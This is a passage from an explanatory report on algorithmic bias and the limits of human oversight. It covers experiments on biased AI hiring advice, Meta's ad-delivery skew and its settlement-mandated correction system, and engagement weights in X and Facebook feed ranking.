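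With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals still favoured German applicants. The generic AI shifted choices towards men and Germans. Its effect on gender discrimination is less clear, because the researchers show it only in charts and describe it in two ways. One passage in their report says that gender discrimination fell with either AI, while *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by the same team, says that the generic AI replaced discrimination against men with discrimination against women. Both can be true if the new gap was smaller than the old one.

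Before the experiment, the researchers asked the professionals which kinds of applicant they favoured. People who said they preferred Italians, for example, chose more Italians. The link between stated preferences and choices was about equally strong in all three groups, with or without an AI, so the fair AI didn't stop its users from discriminating.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". This is right if the professionals are compared with people who had no AI, because some of the generic AI's bias affected their choices. But the generic AI would presumably have chosen far more men on its own, since gender counted heavily in its grades. The professionals blocked most of that bias by ignoring most of the advice.

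They also lost nearly all the benefit of the AI's accuracy:

| | No AI | With generic AI | Generic AI's own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid on a loan of 100 | 109 | 110 | 120 |
| Correct sums by the person hired | 59 | 60 | 65 |

The professionals did about as well as choosing applicants at random would have. The AI's figures may somewhat overstate its performance, because the researchers had too few applicants to set some aside for a separate test. Even so, Gaudeul and colleagues seem right to call this algorithm aversion and not automation bias.

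The generic AI's advice was discriminatory but not usually wrong as a forecast. Professionals who followed it would have earned more, so they had a financial reason to discriminate. The experiment doesn't show how they would respond to an AI whose bias also made it less accurate, like the hospital score that counted low spending as a sign of good health.

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals. The interviewees generally saw their role as representing their employer, and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They were reluctant to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers aren't necessarily representative of the other 1,398, but their answers suggest that a reviewer who notices discrimination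 may let it pass because she assumes that software her employer bought reflects company policy.

### Equally qualified candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave people job candidates who differed mainly in race. They recruited 575 US residents online and analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by the 528 who provided usable data. The jobs ranged from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Each decision involved five male candidates: two White men, two equally qualified men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one clearly unqualified man. Names and memberships, such as a post in a Black student union, signalled each man's race.

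Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got two places.

Each participant made the first decision without AI and the next three with it. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations at different levels of bias. Neutral recommendations included one White candidate and one from the other group. Severely biased recommendations included both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Some moderately biased recommendations favoured White candidates about three-quarters of the time on average, a rate taken from three real language models. The rest favoured the other group equally often.

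This is how often White candidates got two of the three places:

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

Without AI or with neutral AI, participants' choices were roughly even, and the differences between those conditions could be due to chance. With moderately biased advice, participants favoured White candidates about as often as the AI did. When the bias was severe, they favoured them slightly less often than the AI did. Even participants who thought the advice was poor were influenced by it.

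The 90% is a share of decisions, not of the people chosen. If White candidates get two places in 90% of decisions and one place in the rest, each White candidate has a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others has a 55% chance. The impact ratio (55% divided by 95%) is 0.58, well below the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule for American employers. At 75%, the ratio is 0.71, also below 0.8. So moderate bias in the advice produced a large disparity in interviews.

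The participants had no strong reason to resist the AI's recommendations. Suppose Todd and Gary, who are White, are as well qualified as Luis and Pablo, who are Hispanic. The AI recommends Todd and Gary, so the reviewer takes both and adds Luis. She has used the advice to break a tie, without choosing a worse candidate over a better one. She also can't tell much from this one list, because software that picked two of the four men at random would pick two of the same race a third of the time. She would need to see many lists to notice the bias, and each participant saw only one severely biased list.

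The experiment therefore shows how easily reviewers follow an AI's biased recommendations when candidates are similarly qualified. This probably happens often in real hiring, since recruiters have many similar applicants to choose from. But the experiment doesn't show whether people would pass over a clearly better candidate because of an AI's recommendation.

The results also call for caution because the participants were online workers, not necessarily recruiters, and nobody gained or lost a job. The researchers gave them about a minute for each qualified résumé, to match the time pressure in real screening. The analysis excluded the 15% of original decisions in which someone picked the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because an error had made the simulated advice favour the wrong share of candidates.

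The two hiring experiments differ in so many ways that it's hard to say which difference matters most. The European professionals knew about the bias, had money at stake and saw applicants who differed in age, income and education. They could form their own view, even if it was no better than chance. The American participants had little besides the advice to help them choose among four good candidates. The recruiters at Jobindex, who chose a more gender-balanced group than their software suggested, also had real differences between candidates to consider.

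### Errors that people could check

Hiring experiments seldom have a right answer, so they can't show how many errors a reviewer catches. The labelling experiment with 2,784 participants, which the *International AI Safety Report* cites on automation bias, did have one. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed each participant ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly found in the table. The researchers had written the figures themselves. The first three were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. Only the other seven counted, and four of those were wrong.

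Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong, apparently because it took more work. This lowered both the share of the AI's errors they caught (*d*) and the share of its correct figures they rejected (*f*). Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for participants who didn't have to supply a correction, and the difference disappeared once the researchers took other factors into account.

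With a more accurate AI, the extra work might even be useful. If it lowers *d* by 3 percentage points and *f* by 4, the two changes cancel out when four figures in seven are wrong, as in the experiment. When only 5% are wrong, the lower *d* adds about 0.15 of a percentage point to the final error rate, and the lower *f* removes 3.8 points. This assumes that people would respond to the extra work the same way when errors were rare, which the experiment did not test.

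Some participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Suspicion helps when more than half of the figures are wrong, as they were here, but sceptics might do worse than trusting reviewers if the AI were right 95% of the time. An employer therefore shouldn't select reviewers for scepticism on this evidence alone.

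How many errors people caught depended mostly on the type of error. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions, even though those rules were on the screen. A reviewer who doesn't understand the subject will miss such errors even if she looks carefully. Only 21% of people accepted one correct figure that required knowledge of two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

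Early mistakes by the AI did not clearly change how people treated its later suggestions. This is surprising because in other research, people have lost trust in software after seeing it fail. Perhaps those who didn't notice the early mistakes had no reason to lose trust.

### Better software and lazier reviewers

Some reviewers may look less carefully as the software improves. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each for a software engineering job, judging candidates only on mathematical ability. The candidates' details came from an international survey that had tested their maths, so Dell'Acqua knew who was good at it. Recruiters worked with a perfect AI, a good one, a less good one or none, and they knew which.

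Recruiters with higher-quality AI were less accurate than those with lower-quality AI. They spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically. The effect came mainly from more experienced recruiters.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which checking a candidate takes effort but always gives the right answer. Let a correct decision be worth 1 to the recruiter and the effort of a check cost *C*. If she checks, she gets 1 − *C*. If she simply follows an AI that is right with probability *q*, she gets *q* on average. She therefore checks only if

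*q* < 1 − *C*

If *C* is 0.1, she checks every recommendation from an AI that is right 85% of the time, and makes no mistakes. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, she stops checking and gets 5% of decisions wrong. Her decisions are therefore worse with the better AI, until it becomes nearly perfect. In the full model, the AI is more certain about some candidates than others, so she checks only the doubtful ones.

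This result depends heavily on how accurate her checks are. If checking made her right only 92% of the time, she would do better by following the 95%-accurate AI than by checking every recommendation from the 85%-accurate one. Dell'Acqua points out that with imperfect checks, decisions would eventually be better with a very accurate AI than with a useless one. So an employer would have to know how accurate its reviewers' checks are before concluding that it should buy less accurate software.

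Laziness also can't explain every mistake in the experiment. A recruiter who always followed the perfect AI would have made no mistakes, so anyone who made mistakes with it must have overridden good advice. Dell'Acqua found that experienced recruiters' tendency to think for themselves helped them with the weaker AI but hurt them with the perfect one. Some of them seem to have shown algorithm aversion as well as inattention.

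### Two scores for the same college applicant

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually can't knowingly give reviewers worse advice, because it would harm real people. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided this problem at a highly selective American university. They trained two models to predict which applicants the university would admit, one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

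During the 2021–22 admissions cycle, officers saw a score from one of two models, chosen at random for each of 19,545 applications. If one model scored an applicant 5 and the other 7, officers might see either score, and neither was known to be the better estimate. If a higher score made admission more likely, the applicant's chances would depend partly on an arbitrary choice of training data.

Showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which is well within the range of chance. Larger differences between the scores didn't have consistently larger effects. According to the paper's admission rates, applicants were admitted more often with the higher score when the two scores were three points apart, but less often when they were five points apart.

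Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions. This may be right, but the university admitted only about 4% of the applicants whose scores differed, so a rise of 0.42 percentage points would increase an applicant's chances by about a tenth. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 0.2 points to a rise of 1.1, which would increase those chances by more than a quarter. The experiment rules out a large effect, but the effect could still be big enough to matter to an applicant.

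It is also unclear whether the officers considered the scores and resisted them or barely looked at them. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, which the researchers treat as evidence that the scores mattered to officers. But the models had learned to predict admission from past decisions, so the same pattern would appear if every officer had ignored the scores.

The officers had advantages over the participants in the hiring experiments. They were trained staff, they read essays and recommendation letters, and they were not required to admit or reject anyone because of a score. The letters were not part of the models' input. As with the hotline workers who caught wrong risk scores, independent information may have limited the influence of misleading scores.

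### When people and AI do better together

A larger body of experiments tests whether a person with an AI makes better decisions than either alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, a person working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains.

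Adding people usually made the AI's decisions worse when the AI was better than the people to begin with, but when the people were better, the combination usually beat both. A likely reason is that someone who is better at a task is probably also better at telling which of the AI's answers to overturn. So review tends to help least where organisations have the strongest reason to use the software.

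The average loss may not apply to newer systems. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall effect. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people using a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They suspect that part of the gain came from participants answering the questions they knew and otherwise accepting the model's answer. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it helps less as models improve.

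Most experiments also reveal little about how reviewers' behaviour changes as they get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. A doctor might trust a tool more each month, tire of its alerts, or gradually learn when it fails. What she learns from the tool might also change her decisions when she works without it. A trial that shows the same doctor advice for some patients but not others can then give a misleading estimate of the tool's effect, because her decisions without the tool no longer represent those of a doctor who never had it.

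### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

Warning people about a fault doesn't seem to be enough. The Joint Research Centre told professionals that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but they still followed it as often as the fair one. No group used the generic AI without a warning, so the warning may still have had some effect. The professionals were also poor judges of their own behaviour, as those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to follow it than the others.

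Looking for more evidence can also make reviewers more confident in wrong answers. In one of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, participants knew that an older version of GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and they could research its answers online. They became more confident in the answers after doing so, including the wrong ones. Some also received guidance from the model on how to check its claims, but this brought no overall advantage.

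Explanations help reviewers in some cases but not others. The generic AI graded gender and nationality separately, which was a kind of explanation, and professionals who objected to those grades could have discounted them. The nationality grades still moved choices towards Germans, while the gender grades had only a marginal effect. Wilson and colleagues cite research in which explanations reduced over-reliance, more so when tasks were difficult, but say the effect often depends on the type of explanation. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was right.

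Recchia and colleagues tried showing people a model's arguments for both possible answers before they discussed a question with it. The 192 participants faced difficult questions, on which the model was right 75% of the time. Seeing both sides improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. Because the model was right on three-quarters of the questions, a 4-point loss in accuracy on those would, for example, cancel a 12-point gain on the rest.

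Offering a bonus for accuracy made no difference in the labelling experiment, where half the participants could win an extra £0.75 by finishing in the top 10%. The bonus was small and most people could not win it, so a larger one might work better, but it wouldn't help with errors that people lacked the knowledge to recognise.

Responsibility may work differently from pay, since automation bias tends to fall when people have to answer to others for their decisions. But appointing someone as a monitor is not the same as holding them accountable. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

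Wilson and colleagues tested something closer to workplace bias training. Half of their participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and half took it afterwards. In this test, people quickly sort words and pictures by pressing keys, and software measures whether they are faster when, for example, White faces share a key with high-status words. Taking the test first appeared to produce about 13% more choices that went against racial stereotypes. Participants who did so favoured Black and Hispanic candidates more often for high-status jobs and Asian candidates less often for low-status ones.

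The evidence for this is weak. The effect of task order seemed to differ between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the direct comparisons between people who took the test first and those who took it later was statistically significant. Test scores didn't help predict people's choices. Participants who had just sorted faces by race might also have guessed what the experiment was about. The test could have made people more careful for a few minutes without changing how they would treat applicants the following week.

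Reviewers could instead make their own judgement before they see the advice. A review by Bertrand and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, lists delaying the AI's prediction among proposed ways to reduce confirmation bias. Recchia and colleagues had all their participants estimate the answers before talking to the model, so their experiment can't show whether this helped. The child-protection teams in Douglas County were supposed to decide before looking at the risk score, and they rarely changed a decision because of a high score.

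Deciding before seeing the software's advice seems most promising for choices like those Wilson and colleagues studied, where biased advice breaks a tie between good candidates. A recruiter who has already chosen Todd, Luis and Pablo needs a reason to replace Luis or Pablo with Gary. If her employer records her first and final choices, it can also see how often the software changes her mind and which applicants lose their places.

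## Job adverts shown mostly to one sex or race

When an employer advertises a job on Facebook, software selects which advert to show each time a space opens on a user's screen. Nobody reviews these selections, and people who aren't shown the advert may never hear about the job. Researchers outside the company bought job adverts and found that the software showed some mostly to men and others mostly to women, even when the advertiser had asked for both.

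### How an advert reaches its viewers

An advertiser gives Facebook some text and a picture, describes the people who may see them, and sets a budget. Facebook's software usually does the bidding. Each time a user has a space to fill, it runs an auction among the adverts aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

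total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click a link. The quality score is a rating of the advert's text and picture.

Suppose a warehouse advertises for staff without restricting the audience by sex. It bids $2 per click, and its quality score is set to zero for simplicity. The software predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click, so the advert is worth 6 cents in an auction for a man's attention and 4 cents in one for a woman's. There are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, each with one advert space to fill. If the best rival advert is equally likely to be worth anything from nothing to 10 cents, the warehouse wins on average 600 of the men's spaces and 400 of the women's, making its audience 60% male. If the best rival is always worth 5 cents, the warehouse wins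 all of the men's spaces and none of the women's.

An audience can also be uneven when the predictions are equal. Suppose the advert is worth 6 cents for everyone, but other companies pay more to reach women, so the highest competing bid for a woman ranges up to 15 cents. The warehouse's advert again reaches 600 men and 400 women.

### Same settings, different audiences

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook adverts and found both effects. To test the effect of price, they ran the same advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones, as would be expected if women cost more to reach.

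They then advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures. All the adverts ran at the same time, with the same budget and permitted audience. Facebook tells advertisers the sex of their viewers but not their race. The researchers therefore uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, with White voters from some regions and Black voters from others, and inferred viewers' race from the region where each advert appeared.

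The adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was about 90% male and 72% White. The audience was up to 85% female for supermarket cashier adverts and up to 75% Black for taxi adverts. Among people who saw housing adverts, an estimated 27% of the audience for luxury rentals was White, compared with 49% for cheap houses for sale.

To test whether the software was responding only to who clicked, the researchers took five pictures likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made them 98% transparent, so that users saw a white square. When the adverts could be shown to any adult in the United States, the audience was still about 58% men for those with "male" pictures and about 44% men for those with "female" pictures. Users couldn't have been reacting to the pictures, so Facebook's software must have classified them and used the result to predict who would be interested.

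The researchers wrote these few dozen adverts themselves, so we can't conclude from the figures who sees lumber adverts in general. The adverts also differed in the jobs they offered as well as their pictures. More men than women have experience of felling trees, so Facebook could have argued that its software was finding qualified people.

### Similar jobs at different companies

American employment law lets employers prefer people who have the qualifications a job needs. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, therefore compared jobs with similar requirements at employers, or in industries, with very different shares of women:

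| Job | Advert expected to reach more men | Advert expected to reach more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers are women) | Instacart (over 50%) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (perhaps 14% of technical staff) | Netflix (35%) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) |

Someone who can deliver pizza can generally deliver groceries, so if the software considered only qualifications, both driver adverts should have reached about the same share of women. The researchers ran each pair of adverts simultaneously on Facebook and on LinkedIn with three audiences, which gave nine comparisons on each site. They tested the gaps with the same *z* formula that auditors use for hiring rates.

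On Facebook, all nine gaps were statistically significant, and the adverts followed the existing make-up of the workforce. On LinkedIn, only one gap was significant, and only just, with a *z* of about 2.15 against a threshold of 1.96. Even if a system showed adverts evenly, nine tests would produce at least one false positive 37% of the time.

LinkedIn may well have had a smaller version of the same problem that the test missed. The site doesn't report viewers' sex, so the researchers inferred it from each viewer's county, which was missing for 31% to 44% of viewers in the runs with published counts. In one run, women were 49% of the 474 identifiable viewers of the Domino's advert and 54% of the 426 for the Instacart advert. With so few viewers, a gap of less than about 6.5 percentage points would not be statistically significant.

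The researchers had asked both sites to find people likely to apply or click. When they asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps shrank, but at least two of the three comparisons for each job were still significant. An employer can therefore reduce the skew by choosing a different objective, but may not eliminate it.

The paired adverts rule out differences in qualifications as the explanation, but not differences in interest. Women may be keener to deliver groceries than pizza, and the software may have predicted this correctly. It would then be accurate in the same way as the hospital's cost score, but a woman who would have liked the Domino's job would still be less likely to find out about it.

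### What anyone could have noticed

Facebook reviews an advert against its policies before running it, and uses software to look for housing, job and credit adverts that the advertiser hasn't declared. Neither check would have stopped the cashier advert, because its content was unobjectionable and it had not yet been shown to anyone.

The supermarket's recruiter could have seen from Facebook's reports that 85% of viewers were women, but the reports would not have shown viewers' race. She also would not have known whether the cause was the software's predictions, the price of reaching men, or who happened to be online that day. Ali and colleagues could separate these causes only by running several adverts at once.

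She also couldn't ask Facebook to show the advert to more men. To settle earlier lawsuits, Facebook stopped letting advertisers target jobs, housing or credit by sex, age or postcode. Meta, Facebook's parent company, sets such adverts to all genders and generally to everyone from 18 to 65 and over. This prevents employers from deliberately excluding women, but also from correcting an audience that the software has skewed. She could still try another picture. A smaller daily budget might also raise the share of men, as it did in the 2019 test, but fewer people would see the advert.

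The men who missed the advert can't appeal either, because they don't know it existed. Only an audit of many viewings could reveal the pattern, and outsiders carried one out. Korolova worked on all three studies described here, but others have found the problem too. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann note that AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, replicated the 2019 findings with users in Europe.

### The 2022 settlement

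In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing adverts, alleging in *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to decide who saw them. Meta settled within a week. It paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Fair Housing Act then allowed, gave up a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing contacts, and agreed to build a correction, which it called the Variance Reduction System.

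The system compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any advert on Meta's services in the past 30 days. The actual audience is those who have seen this advert. For each audience, the system works out what share of the viewings went to each group. The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares:

variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − actual share|

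If the eligible audience for the warehouse's advert is half male and its actual audience is 60% male, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. The two audiences would match if one viewing in ten moved from men to women.

The system shifts viewings between groups by changing bids. In the first warehouse example, raising the bid for women from $2 to $3 would make the advert worth 6 cents for everyone and even out the audience. The real system can't do this directly, because the part that adjusts bids doesn't receive any individual's sex or race. Instead, that part receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the audience, and predicts whether a higher or lower bid would reduce the variance. For the measurements, Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

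The settlement set targets for housing adverts with at least 300 viewings, and slightly higher ones for those with at least 1,000. In the larger group, 91.7% of adverts had to have a variance of 10% or less by sex, and 81% of adverts had to meet the same limit by estimated race. These limits are fairly loose, since the warehouse advert in the example, with its 60% male audience, would just pass.

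The settlement covered only housing adverts, but Meta extended the system to American job and credit adverts in October 2023. Austin (2023) announced the extension for the company in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* and said that Canadian housing and job adverts would follow within days.

The consultancy Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent. In its first two reports, Guidehouse confirmed that Meta had met the targets. But it recalculated the variances from totals that Meta supplied and compared them with the targets. It ran no adverts of its own and had no access to Meta's internal data, so it could catch a mistake in Meta's arithmetic much more easily than a mistake in the underlying counts.

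### Testing the correction from outside

Imana, Shen and colleagues ran test adverts, which Guidehouse had not done. They bought each advert twice for $20 each time, once labelled as housing to switch the correction on and once without the label. The adverts were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product rather than housing, because Facebook might reject a real housing advert that lacked the label. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure how delivery differed by race and half to measure how it differed by sex.

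The correction greatly reduced the variance by race, from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs. The variance by sex was already under 5% in 15 of the 18 uncorrected adverts, so there was less to correct.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they used the average audience of the corrected adverts as their baseline. This baseline favours the corrected adverts, because they would look close to it even if they all missed the true eligible audience by the same amount. Still, the correction gave golf and hair adverts similar audiences, when they would normally reach very different people.

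Meta's correction seems to do much less for job adverts than for housing adverts. When the researchers labelled the hair advert as housing, 43% to 44% of its viewers were Black. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% with no label. The evidence is weak because they tested only one advert, three times under each label, and it wasn't for a job. But Meta has no legal duty to meet the housing targets for job adverts, and the researchers urge it to publish whatever targets it does use.

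For the same money, the corrected adverts also reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons using the hair advert, both groups saw it less often with the correction than without it. A correction can therefore make an audience more equal without either group hearing about more opportunities.

The settlement counted viewings, not people, so an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a variance of zero if the eligible viewings were evenly split. The targets also gave every advert the same weight, whatever its size. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of viewings, so a company could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most viewings uncorrected. The researchers show that the terms permitted this, but not that Meta did it.

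They also tried a simpler method, spending $5 on each of four groups: Black men, Black women, White men and White women. This generally reached more people in every group than a corrected $20 advert. An employer couldn't do this alone, because of the ban on targeting and because employers seldom know users' race, but Meta could do it for them.

*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) proposes another option, which is for platforms to act on users' stated preferences about adverts for economic opportunities instead of judging relevance themselves. This would help a woman who wants warehouse work but has never clicked on an advert for it. It would help less with the price effect, because a cosmetics company could still outbid a small employer for her attention.

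### After the court's oversight

The court's oversight of Meta was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Unless the court extended it, the settlement no longer requires Meta to meet the targets or pay for a reviewer, even for housing adverts.

A month later, Farah and Jain (2026) announced in *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* that Meta would turn on an automated audience tool, Advantage+ Audience, by default for new housing, job and finance campaigns with default or relaxed audience settings. Advertisers who set tighter limits must choose whether to use it. Anti-discrimination rules had previously kept such tools out of these campaigns, according to *Meta's AI comes for housing and financial services ads*, a newsletter from the advertising agency Gupta Media.

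Letting the software choose from more viewers could make the skew worse. In the 2019 experiment with the hidden pictures, the gap between "male" and "female" adverts was about 4 percentage points when the software chose from a limited list of users, and about 14 when it could choose from the whole country. The correction system may offset this, but Farah and Jain don't mention it, and the outside tests of it came before the change.

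On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook had reinforced stereotypes by showing job adverts for "typically female professions" mainly to women. The institute called the practice indirect discrimination, meaning that a rule can be unlawful because of its effect on one sex even if it never mentions sex. The case followed tests by the campaign group Global Witness in the Netherlands and five other countries. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the institute thought Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. The American correction system does roughly that, but Austin's announcement covered only the United States and Canada.

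France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, reached the same conclusion about sex discrimination on 10 October 2025. It recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to explain how. A Meta spokesperson said, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

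## Social media feeds that promote harmful posts

Social media companies order posts by predicting how each user will react, much as Facebook selects adverts. But people often reply to or share posts they would rather not have seen, so software that predicts reactions accurately can still fill a feed with insults, rumours or gloom. Moderators remove posts that break a platform's rules, but a feed can do harm even when every post in it is allowed.

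### How a post gets its place

X, formerly Twitter, has published more about its ranking than its competitors have. When a user opens the main feed, the software gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. It drops anything older than 48 hours. For each remaining post it estimates the probability *p* of each kind of reaction, multiplies it by a weight *w*, and adds up the results:

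score = Σ *p* × *w*

The software then adjusts some scores. By default, for example, it multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75. After these adjustments, it puts the highest-scoring posts near the top of the feed.

Twitter released its weights in 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calls this the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. X published a new set in August 2026. These are some of the weights in each, as given by *Engagement Weight Calculator* for 2023 and Social Media Today for 2026:

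| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author engages with | 75 | – |
| Copying the link | – | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

In 2023, Twitter gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. Twitter said it had first set the weights so that each type of reaction added about the same amount to the average score, which meant giving rare reactions large weights. If people liked 27 posts for every one they replied to, weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply would make the two count equally overall, so the larger weight doesn't mean Twitter thought replies were 27 times as valuable. Twitter later adjusted the weights to improve its own performance measures.

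Suppose the software must choose between a photo of a park and a post jeering at one party's voters. Priya dislikes the jeer, while Owen agrees with it. The software makes these predictions:

| | Photo, either user | Jeer, Priya | Jeer, Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Reply | 0.4% | 3% | 3% |
| Reply that the author engages with | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| "Not interested" | 0.05% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
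| Report | 0% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Score with 2023 weights | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Score with August 2026 weights | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.13 |

With the 2023 weights, the jeer beats the photo for both users, although both are more likely to like the photo. With the 2026 weights, Priya gets the photo first. Owen still gets the jeer first, because he is unlikely to object to it. Negative weights can keep hostile posts away from people who dislike them, but they do much less for people who enjoy them. (The 2026 scores leave out replies that the author engages with, for which the table has no weight.)

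The weights apply to the predicted chance of each action, not to the number of times users have taken it. *Engagement Weight Calculator* wrongly states that a tweet needs 738 likes to overcome one report. In the example, the 0.02% chance that Priya reports the jeer lowers its score by 0.07, which a 15% chance that she likes it would offset.

### What the published code leaves out

Publishing a feed's code doesn't necessarily reveal the weights used to rank posts. Bekavac and Mayer examined the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X released in September 2025. All 30 weights in the code were set to zero because X stored the real values elsewhere. Readers could see which reactions the software predicted, but not which ones raised a post's ranking. The researchers found 13 points where the running system depended on something X had not released, including the models that make the predictions.

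X published a rewritten version of its algorithm in January 2026. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers thought this release did little to help anyone understand how X works. The August release went further by including the weights and letting outsiders run some of the systems themselves, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes a TechCrunch report.

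Mick, an X user who follows the releases, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weights had since changed, and by late November were 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". Only the ratio matters for ranking, so the penalty had become slightly milder relative to likes, although the number itself was larger. One predicted "not interested" offset about 86 predicted likes in August and about 79 in November. These figures come from one person's reading of the code with an AI model's help, and nobody outside X can confirm that X runs the public code.

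Even a correct weight isn't enough to predict how many people will see a post. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan points out that those posts might have gained less than twice the audience or more than four times, depending on what else was competing for each user's attention and how people reacted. The multipliers were no longer in use by 2025, according to Bekavac and Mayer. The prediction model still received data on whether an author had paid for a blue tick, but the code doesn't show what difference that made.

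### Facebook's weights of 2018

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", with more posts that friends and family would discuss and fewer that people would scroll past. Internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021 show that the company was also worried about a fall in commenting and sharing. Under the new ranking weights, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a simple reshare five, and a substantial comment 30.

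Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Publishers and political parties adapted to the change in Facebook's ranking algorithm. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that its posts had been half positive and half negative before the change, and were now 80% negative.

The weight that Facebook's ranking system gave to angry-face reactions caused similar problems. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook's data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook reduced the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before. In 2020 the company also stopped using predictions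 of reshares to boost posts about politics and health.

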